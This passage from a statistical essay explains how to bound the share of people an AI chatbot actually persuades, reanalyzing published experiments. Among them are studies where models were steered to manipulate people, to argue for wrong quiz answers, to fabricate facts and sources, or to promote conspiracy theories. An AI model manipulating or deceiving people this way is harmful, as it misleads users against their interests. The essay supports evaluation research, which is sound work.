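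Participants gave a score from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers turned each pair of scores into a yes or a no. A belief counted as "flipped" if the person started on the opposite side from the chatbot's goal and crossed the midpoint. It counted as "strengthened" if the person started on the chatbot's side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. Each person could contribute to only one of these measures. The study also recorded whether participants would take an action in principle, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether they would give up or risk some of their bonus.

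The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among people whose initial investment choice went against the chatbot's goal, 327 flipped after talking to the explicitly steered chatbot and 175 didn't, so the odds of flipping were 327/175, or 1.87. After the cards, 153 flipped and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or 3.44. The odds ratio for strengthened investment beliefs was 4.76.

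An odds ratio of 4.76 does not mean that the chatbot strengthened 4.76 times as many beliefs. The shares were 49 percent with the chatbot and 17 percent with the cards, a bit less than three times as many. Nor can it be turned into a persuasion rate on its own. If R is the odds ratio, the treated rate is

p1 = R × p0 / (1 − p0 + R × p0)

and substituting this into the lower bound for θ gives, for R of at least 1,

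lowest θ = (R − 1) × p0 / (1 + (R − 1) × p0)

With an odds ratio of 3.44, the lowest possible θ is 2 percent if the control rate is 1 percent, 46 percent if it is 35 percent, and 66 percent if it is 80 percent.

Akbulut and colleagues report the counts behind their ratios in an appendix. The table below shows ranges calculated from those counts for the explicitly steered chatbot, ignoring sampling error.

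| Outcome | Odds ratio | After cards (p0) | After chatbot (p1) | Range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment belief strengthened | 4.76 | 17% | 49% | 39–59% |
| Investment belief flipped | 3.44 | 35% | 65% | 46–100% |
| Policy belief flipped | 2.10 | 31% | 49% | 26–72% |
| Policy belief strengthened | 1.46 | 47% | 56% | 18–100% |
| Supplement preference flipped | 1.42 | 46% | 55% | 16–100% |
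| Policy petition signed | 1.34 | 34% | 40% | 10–61% |

The largest odds ratio, 4.76 for strengthened investment beliefs, has a floor of 39 percent. Flipped investment beliefs have a smaller ratio, 3.44, but a higher floor of 46 percent.

These rates all compare the chatbot with the cards, which the researchers chose to favor one option over the other, so the control group was also exposed to mild persuasion. A θ of at least 46 percent for flipped investments means that the chatbot would flip at least 46 percent of the people whom the cards would not have flipped. If the control group had read nothing, this lower bound would probably be higher. It would be between 46 percent and the treated group's rate of 65 percent, provided the cards discouraged nobody from flipping.

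The choice of cards also makes the three subjects hard to compare. The explicitly steered chatbot strengthened 59 percent of the eligible supplement preferences and 49 percent of the investment beliefs. But the odds ratio for supplements was 1.04, because the supplement cards, written as customer reviews, strengthened 58 percent on their own. Much of the difference between the supplement and investment odds ratios comes from how persuasive the cards were, so it doesn't show that people resist manipulation about their health more than about their money.

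In the non-explicit condition, the chatbot did worse than the supplement cards. It strengthened 50 percent of preferences, for an odds ratio of 0.73, so the lower bound on θ is zero. This was about 8 percentage points less than with the cards, so at least that share of people would have met the standard after the cards but didn't after the chatbot. They didn't necessarily turn against the supplement. For example, they would include someone whose score rose from 60 to 70 with the chatbot but would have risen to 85 with the cards.

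The behavioral measure in the investment task doesn't fit θ well, even with the counts. In that task, 62 percent of people who talked to the explicitly steered chatbot staked an extra bonus on their chosen portfolio, compared with 52 percent of the card readers. But this outcome counts everyone who staked the bonus, including participants who ignored the chatbot's advice and chose the other fund. The bounds would give a rate of at least 21 percent, but it would be the rate at which the chatbot got people to stake the bonus, not the rate at which it got them to choose the portfolio it recommended.

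### Shares that end on the persuader's side

Some published figures are treated rates with no control rate beside them. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants discussed the proposal with a language model for three minutes before choosing "support" or "oppose". The researchers instructed some models to argue for one side. They gave the others no such instructions, but picked them because their measured views on the topic leaned liberal or conservative. Across 4,538 conversations with both kinds of model, participants chose the model's side 53.7 percent of the time.

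A chatbot with no influence at all would score about 50 percent, so 53.7 percent is only slightly better and doesn't mean that the models persuaded a majority; they didn't. If 65 percent of people would take the liberal side of a proposal without any conversation, a liberal chatbot that everyone ignored would still end 65 percent of its conversations with the person on its side, and a conservative one would end 35 percent that way. The average is 50 percent for this or any other split of opinion, as long as each side gets the same number of conversations.

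The breakdown by type of model supports this. When models were not instructed to argue a side, participants ended 50 percent of conversations on the model's side, and the experiment's comparison between liberal and conservative models found no detectable effect on opinion. With instructions, the share was 60 percent. If the instructed models argued for each side equally often, the control rate is 50 percent and their persuasion rate was at least (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20 percent, and at most 100 percent.

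Aldahoul and colleagues also list the shares by developer, from 69 percent for Mistral's models to 36 percent for Microsoft's. The developers' models argued for different sides, so these shares don't rank their persuasiveness. On gun control, for example, Mistral Large took the liberal side and Microsoft's Phi 4 took the conservative side. A model assigned to the less popular side can score 36 percent without moving anyone away from that side.

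The study also reports odds ratios, but the conversion formula doesn't work for them because they come from a regression that adjusts for party, age and other characteristics and includes a term for each respondent's own leaning. Such a ratio describes how the odds change for a given respondent, so combining it with the control rate of a whole population usually overstates the effect. The formula is exact for the DeepMind ratios because those are calculated directly from the counts.

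A quiz experiment shows what readers can miss when a result is reported without a control rate. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer ten two-choice questions while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or another participant tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus for success. The main result is a "compliance rate", the share of answers that matched what the persuader argued for, which was 67.5 percent with Claude and 59.9 percent with humans.

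Compliance counts every answer that matches the one Claude argued for, including those the quiz taker would have given anyway. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance was 88.6 percent, but people who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, compliance was 45.7 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answer, but wrong answers were much more common than among people who took the quiz alone, who gave them 29.8 percent of the time.

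Because the study had this solo group, we can calculate bounds. They have to use the percentage of correct answers, since the solo group had no persuader to comply with. (This matters because, even when the persuader argued for the right answer, the study's figures for compliance and accuracy differ: 88.6 against 82.4 percent for Claude.)

| Persuader and goal | Alone (p0) | With persuader (p1) | Average effect | Range for θ |
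|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 70.2% | 82.4% | 12.2 points | 41–100% |
| Human, right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 7.8 points | 26–100% |
| Claude, wrong answer | 29.8% | 44.9% | 15.1 points | 22–64% |
| Human, wrong answer | 29.8% | 37.6% | 7.8 points | 11–54% |

These are shares of answers, not of people, because each participant answered several questions of each kind. They are also averages over the whole quiz, and Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on. Its compliance rate began about 13 points above the humans' and fell by about one point with each question, mostly because quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers.

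### When rescaling reverses a ranking

On the quiz, Claude had a larger average effect when it misled people (15.1 points) than when it helped them (12.2 points), but the lower bound on θ was much smaller when it misled them (22 percent) than when it helped them (41 percent). The human persuaders had the same average effect of 7.8 points in both directions, but their lower bound was 11 percent when misleading and 26 percent when helping.

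The reason, as with the two towns earlier, is that one persuader had more answers available to change than the other. People working alone gave the wrong answer 29.8 percent of the time, so an honest persuader could correct only those answers, while a dishonest one could change the other 70.2 percent from right to wrong.

The same thing can happen when an evaluation covers several political issues. Suppose a chatbot raises support for an obscure reform from 10 to 20 percent and support for a popular one from 60 to 68 percent. The average effect is larger for the obscure reform, 10 points compared with 8. Dividing each effect by the share of people who didn't already support the reform gives 10/90, or 11 percent, for the obscure reform and 8/40, or 20 percent, for the popular one.

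A campaign counting votes would still use the average effect. But a safety researcher who wants to know how well unconvinced people resist a chatbot needs θ, and the average effect on a popular issue is misleadingly small for that purpose. If backlash is possible, the full ranges are 11 to 22 percent and 20 to 100 percent. They overlap slightly, so the order is very likely but not certain.

Models or prompts that share a control group keep their ranking after rescaling, because every average effect is divided by the same 1 − p0. In the petition experiment, the combined strategy stays ahead of the factual one whatever the control group's signing rate. Odds ratios calculated from the counts give the same order, because with p0 fixed, a higher ratio always means a higher p1. The true persuasion rates could still be in a different order if the message with the smaller average effect also dissuaded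 more people.

Comparisons across countries, topics or groups of people can mislead because their control rates differ. A version of this problem appears in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders. The AI systems' lead over humans was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among people whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). They note that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. Dividing each average shift by the distance left to the top of the scale would give the share of that distance covered, but not how many people covered it.

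### What can be recovered from each number

| Reported number | What is missing | What it implies about θ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o raises average agreement by 11.76 points out of 100 | The share of each group above a chosen cut-off | Nothing, though at least 11.76% of people moved by some amount |
| 48% of initial opponents support the stance after talking to AI | The same share after a neutral chat | 21–73% among initial opponents, compared with the most successful class of human persuader |
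| AI raises petition signing by 19.7 points | The control group's signing rate, which is in the supplement | At least 19.7% |
| Odds ratio of 3.44 for flipped investment beliefs | The control rate, which is in the appendix | 46–100%, compared with slanted information cards |
| 60% of conversations with instructed models end on the model's side | The share who would take that side anyway | At least 20%, if the models argued for both sides equally often |
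| 67.5% of quiz answers comply with Claude | The share who would give that answer anyway, which the solo group's accuracy supplies | 41–100% for right answers and 22–64% for wrong ones |

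## Is it safe to assume that persuasion pushes nobody the other way?

Taken literally, the assumption that an AI system pushes nobody away is almost certainly false for any message with a large audience. It is tempting because it would shrink most of these ranges to their lowest value, and "46 percent" is much easier to report than "somewhere between 46 and 100 percent". In practice, it matters how many people are pushed away, and research on backlash only partly answers that.

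### What the assumption demands

In the congestion-charge example, 400 people would support the charge without the chatbot. The assumption requires all 400 to still support it after the conversation. *A Binary IV Model for Persuasion* (Yu, 2022) states this requirement as "no dissuaded people". The assumption fails if even one of them stops supporting the charge, even if supporters become more favorable on average.

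A few exceptions would change θ very little. If the chatbot turned one person in the thousand against the position, θ would be 16.8 percent instead of 16.7. But backlash matters more when the average effect is small. If a message raises support by two points overall while turning 2 percent of its audience against the position, it has won over 4 percent, twice as many people as the assumption implies.

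The assumption allows some kinds of backlash. Someone who would have mildly opposed the charge but now opposes it furiously has a 0 for both answers, so this change doesn't affect θ. Only people who would hold the position without the message can violate the assumption. Most research on backlash is about the message's opponents, because theories of stubbornness predict backlash among them. For θ, we mainly need to know whether it happens among supporters and waverers.

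Whether it is safe to assume "no backlash" also depends on what the control group receives. If the control group talks to a human canvasser, the assumption means that the AI system persuades everyone the canvasser would have persuaded. That is hard to believe, since some people will warm to a human but not to a chatbot. The assumption probably also fails for supplement preferences in the DeepMind study, where the chatbot without manipulative instructions did worse than the information cards.

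### The case for the assumption

The assumption is easy to accept for some messages. A card about a registration deadline gives hardly anyone a reason not to register. Yu's example is a farm training programme for former fighters in Liberia. The training should raise what they can earn in legal work, so it shouldn't cause anyone to leave that work.

Jun and Lee give a more general defense in an appendix to the 2019 version of their paper. Their model has a person choosing whether to act without knowing which of two states the world is in. For the congestion charge, the two states could be that it will clear the streets and that it won't. Supporting the charge is worth U (zero or more) to the person if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and not supporting it is worth 0 either way. If the person thinks the charge will work with probability q, supporting it has an expected value of qU − (1 − q).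 The person therefore supports it when

q ≥ 1 / (1 + U)

Someone with a U of 1 has to think the charge is at least 50 percent likely to work. Someone with a U of 3 would gain more from clear streets, so 25 percent is enough.

In this model, the message changes only q, so if it never lowers anyone's q, nobody who would have supported the charge stops supporting it. Jun and Lee prove that the converse also holds, provided that people with the same beliefs differ enough in U. Suppose the message lowers q from 60 to 45 percent for a group of listeners. Some of them will have a threshold of 50 percent and will drop their support. So within the model, assuming "no backlash" is equivalent to assuming that beliefs move only one way.

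Beliefs don't necessarily move only one way. A listener can reasonably lose confidence in a view after hearing an argument for it. If a chatbot trained on a vast amount of writing about congestion charges offers only three weak reasons for one, a supporter may suspect that no better reasons exist. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that even Bayesian learning is compatible with backlash, because people can disagree about what a piece of evidence implies.

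The model also holds U fixed, but a supporter who feels lectured may no longer want to be on the chatbot's side, even if their beliefs about traffic haven't changed.

### Do real messages backfire?

The best-known evidence that persuasion pushes some people the other way is the "backfire effect" that Nyhan and Reifler described in 2010. In their first experiment, 130 American undergraduates read a mock news story about President Bush's defense of the Iraq war. Some versions included a correction, which said that an official report had documented the absence of weapons stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion, compared with 32 percent of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, agreement was 13 percent with the correction and 22 percent without it. Wood and Porter (2016) later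 looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*.

If the outcome is "does not agree with the false claim", these figures imply a backlash share of at least 32 percent among conservatives. Conservatives were about a quarter of the sample, so the correction led at least 8 percent of all participants to agree with the claim when they otherwise would not have. The overall average barely shows this. Weighted by group size, the share who did not agree with the claim was about 75 percent without the correction and 74 percent with the correction.

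But there were only 33 conservatives, and when the researchers ran a modified version in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. A correction about tax cuts did backfire that year. Among conservatives, 36 percent of those who didn't see it agreed with the claim it corrected, compared with 67 percent of those who did. In all, two of the five original experiments produced a backfire effect.

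Wood and Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. An earlier draft, which the journalism institute Poynter (2016) covered, had found one backfire among 36 issues, again on Iraqi weapons. The psychology blog Mind Hacks reported in *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) that corrections had a significant effect on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

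Most AI persuasion experiments are about policies rather than factual corrections, so three experiments by Guess and Coppock are a closer match. Shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, they showed about 2,100 Americans invented research findings for or against gun control. In the other two experiments, about 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and about 680 read research summaries on whether the death penalty deters crime. Guess and Coppock grouped the participants in each experiment by their earlier views and estimated the effects of favorable and unfavorable information separately. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. The one exception was too small to distinguish from zero.

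Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* extends this to many more experiments. According to the summary in *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2025), people moved towards the evidence by about the same amount whatever they had thought before. The book reanalyzes the minimum-wage and gun-control experiments, so it isn't entirely independent evidence.

Backlash does occur when people distrust or dislike the messenger. In one experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, participants who had reason to be skeptical of a correction relied more on the false claim in their written answers. Some reasoned that if "they" denied that a sports arena had caused the government's deficit, it probably had. The same participants' answers on rating scales showed no such effect.

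Velez and Liu asked people to name an issue they cared deeply about, then had GPT-3 write a counterargument to each person's position. In their third experiment, which recruited 2,000 participants, a passionate but civil rebuttal lowered the strength of people's attitudes by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. In the fourth, with 2,017 people, they told the model to attack what the person had said. One reply called free public college "absolutely absurd" and told its supporter to stop expecting handouts. These attacks hardened people's positions, raising their willingness to defend them in public by 0.19 scale points and to make sacrifices for them by 0.18.

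The two experiments used different scales, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tone. The fifth experiment isolated it by randomly assigning people to a civil argument, a hostile one or an unrelated text. The civil arguments made people less willing to defend their positions, while the hostile ones made people more willing to make sacrifices for theirs.

This is real backlash against an AI system's arguments, but θ does not count nearly all of it, because the participants already opposed the model's position and it had no support from them to lose. The result is still a reason for concern about evaluations that let a model use insults or guilt, since a tone that hardens opponents may well put off lukewarm supporters too.

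We can learn little about those supporters from the large AI experiments described earlier, which report how the average effect varies with initial agreement. In the petition study, for example, attitudes shifted mostly among people who weren't already supporters. Perhaps the supporters' attitudes didn't change, or perhaps some became less supportive while others became more supportive.

### What averages in the right direction leave open

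Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their averages can't rule out backlash. Their gun-control experiment, which included a yes-or-no question, shows how much room is left. Among people who had earlier opposed stricter laws, 19 percent supported them in the control group and about 22 percent did after seeing evidence in favor. Among earlier supporters, the figures were 93 and 94 percent. Both groups moved slightly towards the message, if they moved at all. Yet the evidence could have pushed away anywhere from none to all of the 19 percent of earlier opponents who would otherwise have supported stricter laws. Among earlier supporters, it can have pushed away at most 6 percent, because only 6 percent ended up without the position. (These figures ignore sampling error.)

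Splitting the audience further can reveal backlash that doesn't show up in the averages for larger groups, as it did with the conservatives in the Iraq experiment. But it can't reveal all of it, because two people of the same age, party and earlier opinion can still respond in opposite ways. Splitting also produces false alarms. Suppose a message has no effect, and a researcher tests it in 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5 percent level. The chance that at least one subgroup shows a significant effect in the wrong direction is about 40 percent.

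Guess and Coppock also compare how spread out the answers are. If a message moves some people up a scale and others down, the answers tend to spread out. They found a wider spread in one of the minimum-wage conditions than in the control group, but pointed out that this also happens when everybody moves the same way by different amounts. The check adds nothing for a yes-or-no outcome, because the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of supporters, so that share already determines the spread.

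### A formal test

Yu developed a test for experiments in which some people never receive their assigned message. His example is a field experiment by Green and colleagues, in which canvassers encouraged people in six American cities to vote in local elections in 2001. The data cover 18,933 voters, and canvassers reached about 30 percent of those they were assigned to contact.

If nobody is dissuaded, there are three types of voter: those who vote either way, those who vote only if a canvasser reaches them, and those who never vote. If being assigned to a canvasser never makes someone less likely to meet one, there are also three types of contact: people who meet a canvasser only if assigned to one, people who always do, and people who never do. Together these make nine combinations, and each share in the data is the sum of the shares of some of them. For instance, anyone who met a canvasser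 and didn't vote must be a never-voter. The test checks whether any nine non-negative shares add up to what the researchers observed. If none do, at least one assumption is false, though the test doesn't identify which. The visit may have dissuaded some people, or the assignment may have affected voting in some way other than through the visit.

The test is "sharp", meaning that it uses all the information in the data about these assumptions. In a simple chatbot experiment, where everyone in the treatment group gets the message and nobody in the control group does, the nine types reduce to three, and the data fit the assumptions whenever p1 is at least p0. So the best possible test is to check that support didn't fall, overall or in any subgroup. The congestion-charge experiment passes this test even if the chatbot pushed away all 400 would-be supporters. Yu therefore calls the assumptions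 "refutable but nonverifiable".

The test did not reject the assumption for the canvassing data at the 5 percent level. Yu then examined how the results would change if the assumption were wrong by a given amount. The estimates are for compliers, who meet a canvasser only if assigned to one. The last column divides the share mobilized by the 69.8 percent who would not otherwise vote.

| Assumed share kept from voting | Share mobilized | Share voting either way | Persuasion rate θ |
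|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% | 30.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 20.2% | 26% |
| 20% | 27.9% | 10.2% | 40% |

This sensitivity analysis can't establish which row is true, but it lets readers see what each one would require. In the last row, canvassers' visits would have to stop two-thirds of the people who would otherwise have voted from voting, which few readers will believe. Even the 10 percent row requires the visits to stop a third of those people.

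The assumption also affects descriptions of who was persuaded. Yu relies on it to estimate that 88.5 percent of the mobilized voters had voted in the 2000 presidential election, compared with 51.1 percent of the never-voters. The calculation uses net changes. Suppose the congestion-charge chatbot won over 150 people, 75 of them young, and pushed away 50, five of them young. Support rose by 70 among the young and by 100 overall, so the calculation would suggest that 70 percent of the people persuaded were young, when the true figure is 50 percent. A safety team using this method to find out who is most susceptible to a model could draw the wrong conclusion.

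### When people answer partly at random

Some apparent backlash may come from the question used to measure it rather than from the message. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* notes that single-question measures are often unreliable and that earlier research has linked their use to findings of backfire.

Unreliable answers are a deeper problem for θ. Suppose everyone in an audience has no opinion about the congestion charge and answers by tossing a coin, and a message has no effect on them. If each person's toss after the message is independent of the toss they would have made without it, 25 percent of people go from no to yes and 25 percent from yes to no. The backlash share is 25 percent, and the ineffective message has a persuasion rate of 25/50, or 50 percent.

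Real opinions are steadier than that, but not perfectly steady. In the gun-control experiment's control group, 19 percent of the earlier opponents supported stricter laws when asked again within about two weeks, and 7 percent of the earlier supporters no longer did. Together, that is roughly 11 percent of the group. If all of this switching were random, and answers with and without a message varied in the same way, an inert message would "win over" about 5.5 percent of people and "push away" another 5.5. About a third of the group didn't support stricter laws, so θ would be around 17 percent. (Some of these people may have really changed their minds, since the country was in the middle of an argument about guns.)

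The answer depends on whether chance would affect each person's answer in the same way with and without the message. Yu points out that the no-backlash assumption is equivalent to a model in which each person has a single hidden score and the message moves the cut-off for everybody in the same direction. The score has to be the same in both conditions, so any luck that goes into a person's answer must be the same too. Suppose every listener has a 40 percent chance of supporting the charge without the chatbot and a 50 percent chance with it. Every observable fact about the audience is identical whether the luck is the same in both conditions or independent, but θ is 17 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

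### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thought examples like this showed a problem with the whole approach. In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), he criticized what he called fatalism, the idea that each person has a fixed response to every possible treatment, which exists before any experiment reveals it. No data can distinguish two theories that give the same p0 and p1 but pair the answers differently, so he saw no good reason to let a conclusion depend on which theory we pick. He argued that we need only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment to choose between them.

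A campaign that only wants votes can ignore how each person's answers with and without the chatbot pair up, but others do care. A regulator, for example, might think that a chatbot wrongs each person it manipulates, and that annoying 200 other people into the opposite view doesn't make up for it.

Evidence can partly test claims about pairs, since the two rates rule out many values of θ. Dawid's complaint applies only to choosing among the remaining values.

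Another response keeps the counterfactuals but drops the fatalism, giving each person two probabilities of agreeing, one with the message and one without, instead of two fixed answers. This model is more realistic, but it doesn't supply the missing information. Robins and Greenland applied this approach to illness in *The Probability of Causation under a Stochastic Model for Individual Risk* (1989) and found that epidemiological data still couldn't determine even the average probability that an exposure had caused the illness among exposed people who fell ill.

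### Should θ describe answers or attitudes?

Treating each person's agreement as a probability gives the rescaled average effect a sensible meaning, provided the message lowers nobody's probability of agreeing. This is a weaker requirement than never changing a yes to a no. If someone's probability rises from 40 to 50 percent, the message has removed 10 of the 60 points between them and certain agreement, or 17 percent. The ratio (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) is the average of this figure over the whole audience, with more weight on people who were less likely to agree before the message. An inert message scores zero, as it should. But the ratio is no longer the share of people persuaded, because 17 percent could mean that the message moved everyone a sixth of the way to certain agreement or that it moved one unconvinced person in six all the way.

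A researcher can still count persuaded people by defining both outcomes in terms of a stable attitude. For example, a person could count as a supporter if they would say yes more than half the time when asked repeatedly under the same conditions. Random changes in answers then don't count as persuasion or backlash. However, the study needs several questions or repeated interviews instead of one yes-or-no question. It also needs a cut-off, so a person whose chance of saying yes rises from 45 to 55 percent will count as fully persuaded.

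This is usually worth the effort for opinions, since few people would say that a chatbot had persuaded someone who might answer differently an hour later. It makes less sense for votes, donations and signatures. A single act of this kind has consequences even if done on a whim, so θ should describe the act.

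## Does asking people before and after show who was persuaded?

Many studies ask people for an opinion, deliver the message and then ask again. This seems to avoid the fundamental problem, since every participant gives two answers. If someone opposed the congestion charge at noon, talked to a chatbot and supported the charge at 12:10, we would naturally say that the chatbot persuaded them. Counting such people would then give the number persuaded, without any need for bounds.

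In some individual cases, this reasoning is hard to fault. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant whose confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation with a model that argued for the theory. As with Holland's light switch, we can be fairly sure that nothing else happened in those few minutes to cause the change. But most changes are much smaller, and some people would have changed their answer even without the conversation.

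### When the first answer can stand in for Y(0)

A person's baseline answer, given before the message, can differ from Y(0), the answer they would have given at the second interview without the message. Counting the people who switch gives the persuasion rate if everyone's baseline answer equals their Y(0). In that case, researchers observe both potential outcomes for each person who talked to the chatbot, so they can sort all of these people into the four types without a control group.

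If the two differ, the count can be too high or too low. Someone who opposed the charge at first but would have come to support it anyway is counted as persuaded. Someone else may have supported the charge at first and would have stopped supporting it by the second interview if the chatbot had not talked them out of their doubts. θ counts this person as persuaded, but a before-and-after count records no change.

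Unsteady answers, like those of the control group in the gun-control experiment, are the most common reason for a difference.

Unsteady answers distort results more when researchers recruit people for their extreme views. Suppose everyone in a town rates a conspiracy theory at 60 out of 100 on half of all days and at 90 on the other half. A study that recruits only people who rate it above 80 will recruit all of its participants on days when they rate it at 90. When they answer again a week later, they will average 75, a fall of 15 points that no message caused. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

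The interview can also change the second answer. For example, participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. This may be less of a problem than it sounds. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) varied how much they told participants about a study's aims and found little effect on the results. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarizes their work in defense of its own survey about automated nuclear weapons.

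A wish to appear consistent works in the opposite direction, because people who have just said they oppose the charge may be reluctant to say anything else ten minutes later. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs across six studies and found that asking repeatedly made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler then repeated six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the effects in these larger experiments were smaller when people answered more than once. So answering the first question may make people somewhat harder to persuade.

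The remaining problem is that outside events can change people's answers. If a newspaper reveals between the two interviews that the city wasted the money from its last transport levy, some supporters will stop supporting the charge regardless of what the chatbot said. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking the question again immediately after the conversation, but participants then remember their first answer better.

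### A control group that is asked twice

Researchers can measure how many people switch anyway by asking the same question twice in a control group that doesn't get the message. Suppose everyone in an experiment initially opposes the charge, and a coin flip decides who talks to the chatbot. At the second interview, 20 percent of those who talked to it support the charge, and so do 5 percent of those who didn't.

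A study without the control group would report that the chatbot persuaded 20 percent. With it, we have a treated rate of 0.20 and a control rate of 0.05 among initial opponents, and the usual bounds apply:

(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≤ θ ≤ 0.20 / 0.95

so θ in this group is between 0.158 and 0.211. It is tempting to subtract 5 from 20 and announce that the chatbot persuaded 15 percent of the opponents. But the subtraction gives only the net change, and two quite different audiences of 1,000 opponents can produce it:

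| | All who would have switched anyway also switch with the chatbot | None of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Won over | 150 | 200 |
| Would have switched anyway, and still do | 50 | 0 |
| Would have switched anyway, but the chatbot puts them off | 0 | 50 |
| Oppose the charge either way | 800 | 750 |
| Persuasion rate θ | 15.8% | 21.1% |

In both columns, 200 people support the charge after the chatbot and 50 would have supported it without the chatbot, so the net change is 150. But 150 is also the number of people persuaded only in the first column. Even in that column, nobody can tell those 150 people apart from the 50 who would have switched anyway. If we pick someone at random from the 200, we know only that the chance that the chatbot persuaded them is between 75 and 100 percent.

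The raw figure of 20 percent falls inside the range, as it always does when the treated rate is at least as high as the control rate. It equals θ if opponents who would have come to support the charge anyway are as likely as other opponents to support it after the conversation. That seems unlikely, because someone already wavering should be easier to persuade than other opponents, so θ is probably below 20 percent.

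The range is only 5 points wide because few opponents would adopt the position without the AI. It covers only initial opponents. Some initial supporters would have dropped the position without the AI, and a persuasion rate for the whole audience has to include them.

A control group accounts for drift, careless clicking and news that reaches both groups, but it can't remove every kind of bias. Participants who have just had ten minutes of arguments for a congestion charge can easily tell which answer would please, while the control group gets no such hint from a chat about an unrelated subject. If people then say out of politeness that they support the charge, the experiment will still count them as persuaded.

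### Anthropic's study of written arguments

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), one of the best-known early evaluations, used the before-and-after method. Its 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favor of it, and rated the claim again. The argument's score was the average change in support. The study covered 56 claims on 28 topics, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions.

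People wrote some of the arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Five Claude models, now long superseded, wrote the rest under four prompts, including one that told the model to build a logical case and one that allowed it to invent facts and sources. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The human arguments scored highest, but the difference between them and those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. The prompt that allowed fabrication produced the most persuasive arguments of the four.

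Durmus and colleagues checked how much opinions change for reasons other than persuasion by having participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average change was close to zero, as the researchers had expected.

This control is weaker than it looks because people who are certain that water freezes at 0°C will give the same answer twice. The main study deliberately used subjects on which people have less settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, where answers are likely to drift. The control is also a poor test of the wish to please, since a participant who might politely concede a point about space policy would feel silly conceding one about the freezing point of water. Asking about the same 56 claims twice, with an unrelated text in between, would have been more informative. The larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,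 described earlier, come closer to this by comparing opinions after persuasion with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Most of Anthropic's participants either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point. Inconsistent answers often differ by one point, so some of the measured persuasion may be noise. Durmus and colleagues also worried that people had anchored on their first rating and so moved less than they otherwise would have. They warned, too, that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. We can't tell from the study how far these errors cancel out. Its ranking of the models is more reliable than its estimates of how far each one moved people, because errors that affect every argument equally don't change the order.

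Anthropic released the ratings, so anyone can count how many people moved from opposing a claim to supporting it. But there was no control group for the same claims, so we can't compare these counts with a control rate or use them to bound θ relative to reading nothing.

### Conversations with conspiracy believers

A later study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), did ask its control group about the same beliefs. It had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, try to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they found compelling and explained why. The model summarized the theory, and the participant rated how much they believed the summary, from 0 to 100. A random 60 percent then discussed the theory with the model, which responded to their reasons over three rounds. The other 40 percent discussed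 a neutral topic with it, such as the American medical system or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone then rated the summary again.

In the first experiment, ratings fell by an average of 21 percent after the debunking conversation and 1 percent after the neutral one (*Los Angeles Times*, 2024). In the second, which asked about the beliefs less directly, they fell by 19.4 and 2.9 percent. Ratings barely fell in the control groups, so very little of the change was regression to the mean or drift. The effect persisted when the researchers checked 10 days and two months later.

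The study's most quotable figure was that 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory "became uncertain" of it, meaning that their rating fell below the midpoint of the scale. This is a treated rate. To get a persuasion rate, we need the share of the control group that also fell below the midpoint. Here is the range for three possible values:

| Control group below the midpoint, if it were | Lowest θ | Highest θ |
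|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| 10% | 18.9% | 30.0% |

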